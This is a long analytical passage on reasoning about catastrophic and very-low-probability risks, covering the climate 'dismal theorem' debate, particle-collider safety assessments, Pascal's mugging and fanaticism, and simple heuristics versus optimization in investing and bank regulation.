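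Nordhaus also looked for an upper limit on climate sensitivity. In 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core records, temperature and carbon dioxide rise and fall together. This is partly because warming releases carbon dioxide, so the correlation overstates how much carbon dioxide warms the planet and can serve as an upper limit. He put the limit at nearly 11°C and suggested cutting off the distribution at about 12°C. This rules out an infinite result in his model but still allows catastrophic warming. Weitzman's 2011 article cites a study of warming by 11 or 12°C, which found that more than half of today's population would live in places where, at least once a year, people exposed for about six hours would die of heat.

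Time imposes another limit. Climate sensitivity describes warming after the planet has fully adjusted, and the higher the sensitivity, the longer the adjustment takes. Millner illustrates this with a simple formula for warming after t years:

T(t) = S × [1 − exp(−K√t / S)]

S is climate sensitivity and K is a constant. As S grows without limit, T(t) approaches K√t, so even an infinite sensitivity would produce finite warming by any given date. He accepts that this may rule out fat tails for temperature but doubts that it rules them out for consumption. The usual damage formulas leave people with something to consume even if the average temperature reaches the boiling point of blood. If consumption would hit zero at some lower temperature, and there is any chance of reaching that temperature, expected utility is again infinitely bad under the usual utility function, even without a fat tail.

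Estimates of climate sensitivity have narrowed since this exchange. The IPCC's 2021 assessment combined evidence from physical processes, recorded warming and ancient climates, much as Nordhaus had recommended. It kept the best estimate of 3°C, reduced the likely range to 2.5 to 4°C, and judged it very likely (a probability of at least 90%) that the true value was between 2 and 5°C. That leaves around a 5% chance of exceeding 5°C, whereas Weitzman had given the same chance to exceeding 7°C. Including the carbon releases he added raises the 5% threshold to about 7°C, compared with his 11.5°C.

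This makes extreme warming less likely but leaves the shape of the tail uncertain. Suppose the median is 3°C and the chance of exceeding 5°C is exactly 5%. If the probabilities above the median follow a power law, the chance of exceeding 10°C is about 0.2%, compared with 1.4% in Weitzman's 2011 calculation. With a bell curve, it is about four in a billion. It is hard to distinguish these two curves using the evidence that narrowed the middle of the range, and a 0.2% chance might still matter a good deal.

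Nordhaus tried to measure the tail of consumption directly, using past economic disasters. He examined ten-year changes in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output fell by at least 15% in 11% of the cases and by more than half in 1.1%, mostly because of wars and swings in commodity prices. Large falls were common, but the probability of a fall declined quickly enough with its size that the result would be infinite only if γ were about 4 or more, compared with Weitzman's 2.

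That evidence is useful for ordinary disasters but weak for a planetary one, because the countries that collapsed could still trade with others and accept aid, and their people could flee abroad. The tail also looked fatter among the worst declines, though the most extreme all came from Liberia.

### What a policy can change

Nordhaus pointed out that the theorem doesn't include policies. It describes how bad the outlook is, but a government needs to know how much an action would improve that outlook. For example, if nothing could deflect an asteroid, the damage from a collision would be no reason to spend money trying.

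John Horowitz and Andreas Lange, and separately Larry Karp, pointed out that an infinite value for the first guaranteed unit of future consumption shows only that people should set aside more than nothing. Once they have set aside a reasonable amount, future people can no longer be destitute, and the value of another unit is finite.

Millner accepts this reasoning but doubts that anyone can guarantee future consumption. Cutting emissions only changes the odds. He assumes that the probability density of very high temperatures T falls in proportion to 1/Tᵇ, and that consumption falls in proportion to 1/Tᵈ. The expected effect of a policy is then finite only if

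b > 1 + d(γ − 1)

In the Roe and Baker model b is 2, and in DICE d is 2, so γ must be below 1.5. With a steeper damage formula that Weitzman proposed, d is about 6.7 and γ must be below 1.15. By this test, the problem remains after policy is introduced if γ is 2 and cutting emissions doesn't make the tail thinner. But the test still uses the utility function that implies we should pay any price to stop an asteroid, so it doesn't justify the infinite result.

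Waiting to learn is another possible answer. If scientists could discover that sensitivity was very high while there was still time to respond, people could avoid the worst outcomes. The argument from the dam applies here, including its condition that the news must come before the decision. Weitzman thought the news might come too late. By one estimate he cites, if carbon dioxide peaked at 800 parts per million and all emissions then stopped, the concentration would still be about 650 a century later and about 500 after a thousand years, compared with 280 before the industrial revolution. He conceded that spending on clean energy may also prove an irreversible mistake, and that nobody had properly modeled how fast people would learn.

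### Whose loss counts

Nordhaus infers from modest spending on asteroid defense that people don't regard extinction as infinitely bad. Millner replies by constructing a society in which every person's utility has a lower limit, but the limits differ and a few people are extremely averse to risk. Those few dominate the sum of everyone's utilities, so the society's total utility can fall without limit even at a level of consumption above zero. Small samples of the population are unlikely to include these highly risk-averse people.

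The result requires a population with no upper limit on risk aversion, which is unrealistic. It also assumes that we should add people's utilities exactly as he has scaled them. The result is better evidence against adding up preferences this way than against Nordhaus's view of asteroids.

Millner's other, more basic objection is that Weitzman and his critics describe the future by one person's utility, as if the population stayed the same, even though people die when consumption falls toward zero. This approach can allow for deaths only if that utility is read as the average for whoever is alive. Average utility is a poor measure when the population changes. If everyone is miserable, adding someone slightly less miserable raises the average, even though that person's life is not worth living. Total utility avoids that problem, but it can favor a vast population whose lives are barely worth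 living over a smaller and happier one.

Millner prefers to value a society by adding up how far each person's utility exceeds a fixed positive level. If ten people each have a utility of 5 and the level is 1, their society is worth 40, and an empty world is worth 0. Extinction is then a finite loss, but it could be enormous if the calculation includes everyone who might have lived later.

### Several catastrophes and one budget

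Nordhaus wrote that anyone who accepted the dismal theorem would "dissolve in a sea of anxiety", because there are so many possible catastrophes. Weitzman called this guilt by association. He counted about half a dozen other serious threats, including pandemics, nuclear proliferation, asteroids and runaway computer systems, and said that each might deserve its own rough analysis. He considered climate change more worrying than most of them. Astronomers know roughly how often large asteroids strike, and by his figures such a strike in the next two centuries is thousands of times less likely than extreme warming. He was less worried about genetically modified crops because evolution has already produced countless combinations of genes.

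He is right that the first danger doesn't disappear because there is a second danger, but the second does affect how much to spend on the first. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that a society facing several catastrophes can't judge each one in isolation, and that it may be wrong to prevent them all even if the benefit of preventing each exceeds the cost.

The formula for willingness to pay shows how this can happen. Suppose there are two separate dangers, each with a 0.5% chance of destroying civilization, and λ is 100. If only one of them existed, people would give up as much as 33% of their consumption to remove it, so removing it at a cost of 30% would be worthwhile. Removing both would cost 60%, but people would give up at most 50% for that, because each further sacrifice hurts more as they become poorer. They should therefore remove only one.

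Real precautions cost far less than 30% of consumption, so this conflict may be mild in practice. But it becomes severe if analysts give every catastrophe nearly infinite weight, as the dismal theorem implies without a floor. A society could then justify spending almost everything on the first danger it examined.

### Leaving out the tail

Nordhaus rejects the infinite result but concludes that analysts must be extremely careful to include extreme events. He imagines officials deciding how close to a fault line people may build. Considering only earthquakes that happen at least once a century, they require a distance of 100 meters. They then add earthquakes that happen once in a thousand years, once in ten thousand, and so on. If the required distance keeps growing, there is no best rule, and he calls this strong tail dominance. If it grows for a while and then settles, there is a best rule,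 but officials who considered only the first group of earthquakes would have set the distance far too short. Nordhaus found no proof of strong tail dominance in climate change.

The weaker claim is that extreme outcomes can dominate a calculation, so leaving them out is an error. This holds if an outcome's harm is large enough, compared with everything else at stake, to make up for its low probability, even if the harm is finite and the distribution isn't Student's t. Whether climate change or AI meets that condition has to be assessed separately for each.

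Climate modelers have made this error in at least two ways. One is to apply a formula for mild warming to much higher temperatures. Weitzman calculated that, with the formula from DICE, warming of 10°C would reduce output by 19%. If the economy grew by 2% a year for two centuries, people would be 44 times as rich as today, instead of 55 times as rich without the warming. Weitzman acknowledged that Nordhaus had intended the formula only for low temperatures. The other way is to run too few simulations. If a computer draws 1,000 losses from the 1/x distribution, there is about a 90% chance that none will exceed 10,000, so their average will usually leave out the losses that matter most.

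Weitzman also explained what to do when experts disagree about the tail. If one adviser tells a homeowner that fire insurance is unnecessary and an equally credible one says it is essential, the homeowner shouldn't decide by tossing a coin, because an uninsured fire costs much more than an unneeded premium. The same applies to his two distributions for climate sensitivity. The fat-tailed one gives a 1.4% chance of exceeding 10°C, and the other gives less than one in a million. Someone who thinks each is equally likely to be correct should use about 0.7%, which is half the fat-tailed estimate but thousands of times the other.

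This argument gets weaker as the frightening theory becomes less credible. If the theory has a 50% chance of being true, the argument is persuasive, but at one in a billion it again faces the problem of Nordhaus's asteroid and the general problem of very small probabilities. The argument also applies to remedies. Weitzman wanted research on reflecting sunlight away from the Earth in an emergency, but he warned that this has fat-tailed dangers of its own, and that carbon dioxide buried underground might escape.

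## A particle collider and very small probabilities

In 1999 some people began to worry that a physics experiment might destroy the Earth. Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. A letter in *Scientific American* raised the fear that it might create a black hole. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article about such fears, the physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible. But he also compared strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that the collider might produce, to a science-fiction substance that freezes an ocean on contact. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, suspected that this comparison had set off the wider alarm.

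### Why physicists thought the colliders were safe

Wilczek, Jaffe, Busza and a fourth physicist then reviewed the dangers. Their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* found that gravity in the collisions would be far too weak to make a black hole. They also considered whether empty space might be unstable, so that a violent collision could tip it into a different state that would spread at the speed of light, destroying everything. For this risk they relied on cosmic rays, fast particles that have been colliding throughout the history of the universe. About 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions have happened close enough for the effects to have reached us, and RHIC would add about 2 × 10¹¹. That puts the risk below about 2 in 10³⁶.

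Strangelets were harder to dismiss. They would contain strange quarks as well as the two kinds found in ordinary matter, and a dangerous one would absorb atomic nuclei until it had consumed the planet. For this to happen, strange matter would have to be more stable than ordinary matter, very small lumps of it would have to survive, they would have to carry a negative charge, and the collider would have to make one. Experts thought each of these unlikely. The Moon's survival through billions of years of cosmic ray impacts was further evidence against the danger.

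Dar and colleagues noticed a gap in the argument from the Moon. A strangelet made by a cosmic ray would be moving so fast that it would probably break up inside the Moon, but one made in a head-on collision at RHIC might be almost at rest. So they looked at cosmic rays that hit each other head-on in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would end up in new stars and make them explode, and astronomers don't see enough exploding stars for this to be common. From this, Dar and colleagues calculated a risk of at most 2 in a billion for each year of running the collider. Jaffe and colleagues pointed out that this bound also fails if strangelets last long enough to do harm on Earth but decay before they reach a star. They thought such assumptions far-fetched and based their case for safety mainly on theory.

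The fear returned with the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a more powerful machine near Geneva. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, 2008) calculated that cosmic rays had already produced collisions equivalent to those of about 100,000 LHC research programs on the Earth and 10³¹ in the visible universe. Some theories with extra dimensions allowed the LHC to make tiny black holes, but physicists expected these to evaporate at once. If such black holes were stable instead, those made by cosmic rays would long ago have stopped inside the Earth if electrically charged, or inside very dense stars if neutral, yet the Earth and those stars still exist. Ellis and colleagues concluded that there was no conceivable danger.

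### How small is small enough?

The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent thought other physicists had misinterpreted their own numbers. Dar and colleagues had written that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. If the risk were 2 in a billion a year, the chance of destroying the Earth in that time would be about 63%.

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied the bound on the risk from RHIC's planned ten years, 2 in 100 million, by a world population of 6 billion to get 120 expected deaths. He doubted that anyone would have approved an experiment certain to kill 120 people. The first version of the Brookhaven review had described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", but the remark was withdrawn after Kent criticized it. He also compared the collider with British rules for nuclear waste, which aimed to keep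 the risk of accidents that might kill about five people below one in a million a year. Applying the same standard to an accident that would kill everyone on Earth would require a risk below about 1 in 10¹⁵ a year.

These figures are upper limits, and Kent says the true risk may be zero. He argues we should judge a bound by asking whether we would go ahead if the risk were that high. This resembles Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule of using the least favorable plausible probability. Kent's test is a reasonable way to check whether the astronomical evidence is enough by itself, but it leaves out the theoretical reasons for thinking that dangerous strangelets don't exist.

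### When the safety argument may be wrong

A physicist who calculates a probability of disaster assumes that the calculation is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how much this assumption matters when the answer is very small. If X is the disaster and A means that the safety argument is sound, then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the safety report's argument, if sound, implies a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster. Suppose also that the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being seriously flawed, and that the chance of disaster would then be one in ten thousand. The flawed case contributes 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or one in ten million. That is a hundred times the report's figure, so almost all of the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

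Calculating a much smaller probability wouldn't reduce the overall risk much. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, one of the LHC reviewers, spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 1 in 10⁴⁰. If his argument had the same chance of being flawed as the one in the example, the total probability of disaster would still be about one in ten million.

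If the report's estimate of one in a billion is mistaken, the danger could be much larger than the report claims but only slightly smaller, because the estimate is already close to zero. An estimate of 30% could just as easily be too high as too low.

To estimate how often scientists make serious mistakes, Ord and colleagues started with retractions. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000, and a statistical model gave an estimated rate of 1 to 10 in 1,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat this as a minimum, because many flawed papers are never retracted. To estimate how often scientists make arithmetic errors, they used studies of hospitals, where staff gave the wrong dose about 1% to 2% of the time even though lives depended on it. Assuming that scientists are more careful, they suggested a one-in-a-thousand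 chance of error in each simple calculation. The strangelet bound that Dar and colleagues derived takes about 30 steps. Even with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error at each step, the chance of at least one error is 0.3%.

Correct arithmetic can also rest on a bad model or theory. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had overlooked how one form of lithium would react. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated an age for the Earth that was too low, 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet.

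These error rates are only a rough guide to particle physics. Calculating a drug dose is different from doing a calculation about stars, and many mistakes don't change the conclusion. The relevant probability is that of a flaw that removes the reason for thinking the collider safe, which is probably lower than the probability of any flaw at all.

But the RHIC argument had a flaw that experts missed for years. About five years after the collider started running, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) objected in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that a clean record, such as the Earth's survival, is poor evidence of safety when the danger is extinction. They tried to repair the argument using the Earth's age. If cosmic catastrophes were common, they reasoned, most intelligent life would have appeared on planets older than ours. They concluded that the risk from accelerators was below 1 in 10¹²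 a year.

In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, Kent found an error in the repair. If catastrophes destroy planets at a constant rate, a planet that formed late is as likely as one that formed early to survive long enough for intelligent life to evolve, so we can't infer that rate from the Earth's date of formation. The reasoning works only for catastrophes that could also ruin a region before its planets form. In their extended paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes. They rely on the Earth's age only for the collapse of empty space, and use the survival of other planets and old stars for the remaining dangers.

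### The number nobody has

The formula also needs the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, and nobody knows how to estimate it. The table keeps the other two numbers from the example and uses a world population of 6.5 billion, as Ord and colleagues did.

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Total chance of disaster | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 1 in 100,000 | 65,000 |
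| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 10 million | 660 |
| 1 in a million | about 1 in 500 million | 13 |

Physicists have some reason to favor the lower rows, because a flaw in a safety argument doesn't make the danger real. Jaffe and colleagues noted that the assumptions that invalidate the astronomical bounds would not make RHIC any more likely to produce a dangerous strangelet. All four unlikely conditions would still have to hold. But if the flaw is in the theory of quarks, the reasons for thinking those conditions unlikely may be wrong too.

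Ord and colleagues thought physicists should have to defend a low probability of disaster even if their safety argument was flawed. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the safety argument had only a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume this without further argument. But it would be just as unjustified to assume that the chance is above 0.15%, so their calculation can't show that the LHC was too dangerous to run.

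It does show that more checking was worthwhile. If three independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that all three are flawed is one in a billion. Ord and colleagues praised the work behind the LHC's black hole argument because each part covers the possibility that an earlier part fails. The gain is smaller when the arguments share assumptions, and Kent warned that the astronomical bounds depend on some of the same theory as the direct arguments against strangelets. Ord and colleagues also recommended that one team try to show that an experiment is dangerous while another assesses it neutrally.

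People who keep paying attention to a disaster that experts give a one-in-a-billion chance are therefore not necessarily neglecting probability. They may accept the experts' calculation but doubt that anyone can be that sure of an argument. That doubt justifies an independent review, which costs little compared with a collider, but justifying cancellation would require a better estimate of the missing number.

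### Pascal's mugger

Taken too far, this reasoning would make every decision depend on remote possibilities. For example, nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way it could, and that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two possibilities cancel out.

They don't always cancel out. In a thought experiment that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2007, described in EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, a stranger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the idea into a dialogue, *Pascal's mugging* (2009), in which a mugger offers Pascal a huge reward for his wallet. Pascal maximizes expected utility, and he thinks twice as many happy days are always twice as good. If he thinks there is a one-in-a-quadrillion chance that the mugger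 will keep his word, he will hand over the wallet once the mugger promises something worth more than a quadrillion wallets.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested that a promise should become less believable as the number of lives at stake grows, because very few people can ever affect so many others. If the probability falls as fast as the reward rises, the mugger gains nothing by promising more. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky objected that this could also lead people to dismiss claims that are probable enough to take seriously.

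Munthe (2019), in *The Black Hole Challenge*, sees a similar problem in arguments about human extinction. If extinction is so bad that we must investigate even a vague possibility of it, there is no obvious point at which to stop.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on AI risk, answers that this objection is not relevant to AI because the claimed probabilities of disaster are "very far from tiny". The essay is right that a 5% risk is nothing like a mugger's promise. But its reply works only if those claims have some basis, since a mugger could also claim to be 5% likely to keep his word.

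Philosophers use the word *fanaticism* for the view that a tiny probability of a large enough gain is better than a modest gain for certain. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show why it is hard to avoid. In one example, a dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 99.9%, then for one that gives a hundred years with 99.9% of that probability, and so on. Each trade seems better than keeping the ticket she has, but after 50,000 trades her ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working. To avoid that result, she must either refuse some trade no matter how much larger the prize is, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C. The same problem arises with losses, where the fanatic accepts a terrible harm for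 certain to remove a tiny chance of a much larger one.

A summary of Christian Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* describes a middle position, in which people's preferences are incomplete and neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical. This position avoids some of the paradoxes, but it does little to help a government decide whether to pay for protection against a very unlikely disaster.

### Ways to ignore tiny probabilities

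The simplest remedy is to ignore any probability below a threshold, such as one in a million. Munthe objects that the threshold is arbitrary. Some officials at Brookhaven and CERN, the laboratory that runs the LHC, discussed using the risk of extinction from an asteroid, roughly one in a billion a year, as the limit for a collider's risk. Kent replied that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not be excused on the grounds that everyone dies eventually.

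A threshold also makes decisions depend on how people describe a danger. Suppose a regulator ignores risks below one in a million. If a machine has a one-in-500,000 chance of causing a disaster, the regulator will take it seriously. But if an analyst divides that risk equally among four possible causes, each has a chance of one in two million, and the regulator may ignore them all. The regulator also can't just compare the threshold with the probability in a safety report, because the chance that the report is wrong may put the total risk well above the threshold.

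Another remedy is to limit how good or bad an outcome can be. Nordhaus and Millner favored this solution for infinite expected losses from climate change. It stops the mugger, because beyond some point a larger promise is hardly worth more. But Beckstead and Thomas find a limit on badness especially hard to believe, since another year of suffering seems as bad as the one before. Suppose the badness of losing N billion lives is N/(N + 10), which never exceeds 1. Losing 10 billion lives for certain then scores 0.5, and a 50% chance of losing a trillion scores slightly less. A government using this scale would choose the gamble, although its expected death toll is fifty times higher.

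*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) adds that avoiding fanaticism can make a choice depend on remote events that it cannot affect, including events in ancient Egypt. If total value has a limit, for example, the value of another good life depends on how many good lives there have already been. A limit also does little to settle the collider dispute, which is about the probability of a finite loss.

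A government could instead require positive evidence of a mechanism that could cause the disaster, much as Gardiner required threats to be realistic. This is probably the most useful of these remedies in practice, because it excludes both the pencil and the mugger while leaving strangelets open to investigation. Munthe objects that someone still has to decide how much evidence is enough and how much to spend looking for it, which is the problem the requirement was supposed to solve. The requirement also offers no protection against mechanisms that nobody has thought of. The designers of the Castle Bravo test had no evidence beforehand that the lithium they had overlooked would matter. Fallout from the test reached a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew.

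## Portfolios, bank capital and simple rules

All the remedies for very small probabilities still need someone to judge how likely or how credible a disaster is. The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long argued that under real uncertainty people often do better without probabilities. He studies heuristics, simple decision rules that deliberately ignore part of the information. Many psychologists think these rules save effort but lose some accuracy. Mousavi and Gigerenzer (2014) argue in *Risk, uncertainty, and heuristics* that under uncertainty heuristics may lose no accuracy, and that a heuristic can be more accurate because it is simple.

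One of their examples is a quiz question about whether Detroit or Milwaukee is larger. German students answered correctly 90% of the time and American students 60%. Most of the Germans had never heard of Milwaukee, so they picked the name they knew. This rule works because large cities tend to be better known than small ones, and it would fail for a small town famous for an accident. Gigerenzer therefore claims only that a simple rule suited to its environment can beat a method that uses more information.

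If he is right, that might help defend focusing on the worst case, since maximin is also a simple rule that ignores information. The best-known evidence for his view comes from investing.

### Dividing money equally

In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz published a method for dividing money among risky assets, and he later shared a Nobel Prize for it. The investor estimates each asset's average return, how much that return varies, and how the assets move together. The method then finds the mix with the highest average return for a given amount of risk. But when Markowitz invested for his own retirement, he split the money 50-50. Gigerenzer likes to tell this story, and Collins quotes his version in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*.

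The general form of the rule is to put an equal share, 1/N, into each of N assets. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared it with 14 optimizing models on seven sets of market data. Each month, they used the previous ten years of returns to calculate each model's portfolio, then recorded what that portfolio earned over the following month. They compared the strategies on three measures: the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the safe interest rate divided by the standard deviation of that return; the amount of trading required; and the safe return an investor would accept in place of the strategy. None of the 14 models was consistently better than equal division on any of these measures.

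The table gives monthly Sharpe ratios for three of the datasets, from a 2006 draft of the paper, *1/N*.

| Dataset | Markowitz's method with hindsight | Markowitz's method on new months | Equal division |
|---|---|---|---|
| US industry sectors | 0.385 | 0.079 | 0.188 |
| International stock indexes | 0.209 | −0.072 | 0.128 |
| US stocks by size and value, with market factors | 0.536 | −0.003 | 0.175 |

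In the second column, the investor already knows the averages for the whole period, and the method does far better than equal division. So there is nothing wrong with the theory if the inputs are right. In the third column, the investor has to estimate them from ten years of data, and the advantage disappears. With the international indexes, the share of the portfolio that the method put into American stocks ranged from −105,096% to 32,176%. (A negative share means borrowing an asset in order to sell it, which investors call short selling.)

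Using figures typical of the American stock market, DeMiguel and colleagues also calculated that Markowitz's method would need around 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal division with 25 assets, and around 6,000 months (500 years) with 50.

The result is weaker than Gigerenzer makes it sound. DeMiguel and colleagues say in the draft that they are using equal division as a benchmark and not recommending it. Some of the models did about as well. One of them ignores average returns, forbids short selling and looks for the portfolio whose returns vary least. It had a higher Sharpe ratio than equal division in four of the six datasets for which the draft gives results, although most of the differences were not statistically significant.

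### Why ignoring data can help

Neth, Meder and colleagues, in *Homo heuristicus in the financial world*, a paper that Gigerenzer co-wrote, explain the result with a standard formula from statistics. Leaving out random noise in the thing being predicted:

prediction error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a method's predictions are from the truth on average. Variance is how much the predictions change from one sample of data to another. Equal division estimates nothing, so it has no variance, but it is biased whenever the assets really differ.

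Suppose the true average returns of two assets differ by 2 percentage points a year, and the yearly gap has a standard deviation of 20 points. An investor who assumes there is no difference has a squared error of 4. An investor who uses the average gap over the past n years has no bias, so the expected squared error is the variance of that average, 400/n. After ten years it is 40, ten times the error from ignoring the data, and it falls below 4 only after a century. If the true difference were 10 points, ignoring the data would produce a squared error of 100, and five years of data would be enough to do better.

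More assets make the problem worse. Markowitz's method needs (N² + 3N)/2 estimates for N assets, which is 65 for ten assets and 5,150 for a hundred. It also magnifies small estimation errors. For example, two assets might both return 8% a year on average, with a volatility of 20%, and move almost exactly together. The best portfolio is half of each. But if the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9%, the method puts 635% of the money into the first asset and −535% into the second. That portfolio still returns 8% on average, but it is about 30% more volatile than an equal split. With ten years of data, the estimated gap between the two average returns would be wrong by at least one percentage point about a quarter of the time.

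Neth and colleagues conclude that simple rules tend to do better when uncertainty is high and there are many options but little relevant data. In simulations, DeMiguel and colleagues found that optimizing models can be expected to do better when the data go back a long way, there are few assets, and the best portfolio is far superior to the equally weighted one.

Instability also favors simple rules, because old data may describe a market that no longer exists, so an investor can't reduce the variance just by using a longer record. This is also a reason not to take the 500-year figure literally, since it assumes the market stays the same throughout.

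### Better estimates or no estimates

Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), in *In Defense of Optimization*, blame the short samples. Researchers usually feed the models average returns from the last five or ten years, which can be absurd forecasts. Collins repeats one of their examples. In February 2009, after the stock market crash, the five-year return was −5.66% on American stocks and about 3% on bonds. Anyone who took these as forecasts would expect stocks to be riskier and less profitable than bonds, and would have no reason to own them.

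According to an interview with Page by Amanda White, the three built more than 50,000 portfolios from 13 datasets. They found that optimized portfolios usually beat equal division when expected returns came from longer samples, or even from made-up but plausible assumptions. They called equal division "a capitulation to cynicism". All three have worked for or with State Street Associates, which advises institutions on allocating their money, so they have a professional interest in optimization. Kritzman and colleagues (2025) still defend the result.

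Their reply is a good answer to the claim that optimization is useless. It is less damaging to Gigerenzer's position, because an investor who sets expected returns by judgment also avoids estimating them from recent data. Like equal division, these assumptions have no sampling variance. They beat equal division if they are less biased, which depends on the investor's judgment.

Later tests have not settled the matter. *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) repeated the original comparison with data up to 2023, including the 2008 crisis and the pandemic. More strategies beat equal division than before. On one dataset, Markowitz's own method had a Sharpe ratio of 0.42, compared with 0.19 for equal division. But no strategy won on every dataset, even when the models used all the available past data. That counts against the claim that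 longer samples are enough, though it doesn't test the claim about plausible assumptions.

*In Defense of Portfolio Optimization* (Allen, Lizieri and Satchell, 2019) found that investors with even modest forecasting ability gain a lot from optimizing. Collins doubts that people have the kind of forecasting ability the paper assumes. He also cites a 2018 paper by Hsu and others, which found that most claimed improvements over equal division disappear after correcting for data snooping, where researchers try many methods on the same data and report the ones that worked. Collins used to repeat the 500-year story but has decided to stop.

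Another problem he raises is how to choose N. If an investor can buy two bonds and three stocks, dividing the money equally among all five puts 60% into stocks, while dividing it equally between stocks and bonds first puts 50% into stocks. Treating every state of the world as equally likely has the same problem.

### Trusting the data less

Parpart, Jones and Love gave a different explanation of why heuristics work in *Heuristics as Bayesian Inference under Extreme Priors* (2018). They studied two heuristics that Gigerenzer's school made famous. Tallying counts the clues for and against each option without weighting them, and take-the-best decides by the most reliable clue on which the options differ. They proved that both are equivalent to Bayesian inference with an infinitely strong prior, meaning an initial belief that no amount of data could change. Ordinary regression, which relies only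 on the data, is the opposite extreme. In their simulations, models between the two extremes did best.

The two assets from before show how this works. Suppose the investor thinks, before seeing any data, that true differences in return are usually small, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation τ of 2 points. If σ is the standard deviation of the yearly gap, 20 points, the best estimate of the true difference is the measured one multiplied by

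τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

After ten years this is 4/44, or about 9%, so a measured difference of 6 points should count as about half a point. The expected squared error is 3.6 for an investor who weights the data this way, 4 for one who ignores them and 40 for one who takes them at face value. Ignoring the data is therefore a very small mistake. It is more serious after a century of data, when the expected squared error would be 2 with the correct weighting and still 4 for the investor who ignores them.

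This may also be why some of the Bayesian models that DeMiguel and colleagues tested did badly. One of them pulls the estimated returns toward a common value, but in their data it moved them only 31% to 66% of the way, while the right amount in the example is 91%. DeMiguel and colleagues agree that the model still relied too much on the estimated averages.

If Parpart and colleagues are right, a heuristic does well because its built-in assumptions are close to the truth, not because it is simple. Someone who follows a rule that doesn't use probabilities still assumes something about the world, even if they never state it. That makes it harder to defend such a rule just by pointing out that nobody knows the odds.

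### A rule of thumb for bank regulators

Bank failures are closer to catastrophe than a disappointing portfolio is. In August 2012, Andrew Haldane, the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, applied Gigerenzer's argument to bank regulation in a speech called *The dog and the frisbee*. Working out where a frisbee will land is a difficult physics problem, but a dog can catch one by running so that the angle of its gaze stays roughly constant. Haldane and Madouros (2012), who wrote the speech together, thought regulators had made their work too complicated. There were more regulators than before, and some had doctorates in physics, but none had predicted the financial crisis.

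The dispute was about how to measure a bank's capital, the money that belongs to its owners and absorbs its losses. The simple measure is the leverage ratio, which is capital divided by total assets. The complicated one divides capital by risk-weighted assets, in which each asset is weighted by how risky it is supposed to be. Suppose a bank has $3 billion of capital and $100 billion of assets, made up of $80 billion in mortgage securities, which count at 20% of their value because they look safe, and $20 billion in business loans, which count in full. Its risk-weighted assets are $16 billion plus $20 billion, or $36 billion, so its capital is 8.3% of them, slightly above the 8% that international rules then required. But its leverage ratio is only 3%, and it would have no capital left if the securities lost 3.75% of their value.

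The risk weights are estimates, many of them calculated by large banks with their own models, so they have the same problem as the estimated returns in a portfolio. A summary by the Bank of England (2012) reports that in Haldane's tests the leverage ratio, and measures of capital based on market prices, predicted bank failure better than both risk-weighted measures and models that combined many indicators.

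The economists and psychologists who followed this up were more cautious. *Taking Uncertainty Seriously* (Aikman, Galesic and colleagues, 2014), on which Gigerenzer worked with Bank staff, found that simple methods can "sometimes" do better than complex ones for calculating capital requirements, especially when data are scarce. Aikman and colleagues (2021) kept the word "sometimes" in the journal version.

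Neth and colleagues illustrate one such method, a short series of yes-or-no questions called a fast-and-frugal tree. If a bank's assets are more than 25 times its capital, the regulator classifies it as high-risk and asks nothing else. The bank in the example would fail this test, since its assets are 33 times its capital. If a bank passes and its loans are less than 1.5 times its deposits, it is classified as low-risk. If its loans are higher than that, the regulator looks at how much of the bank's funding comes from other financial institutions and the markets. In simulations, such short trees performed about as well as standard statistical models, but not better.

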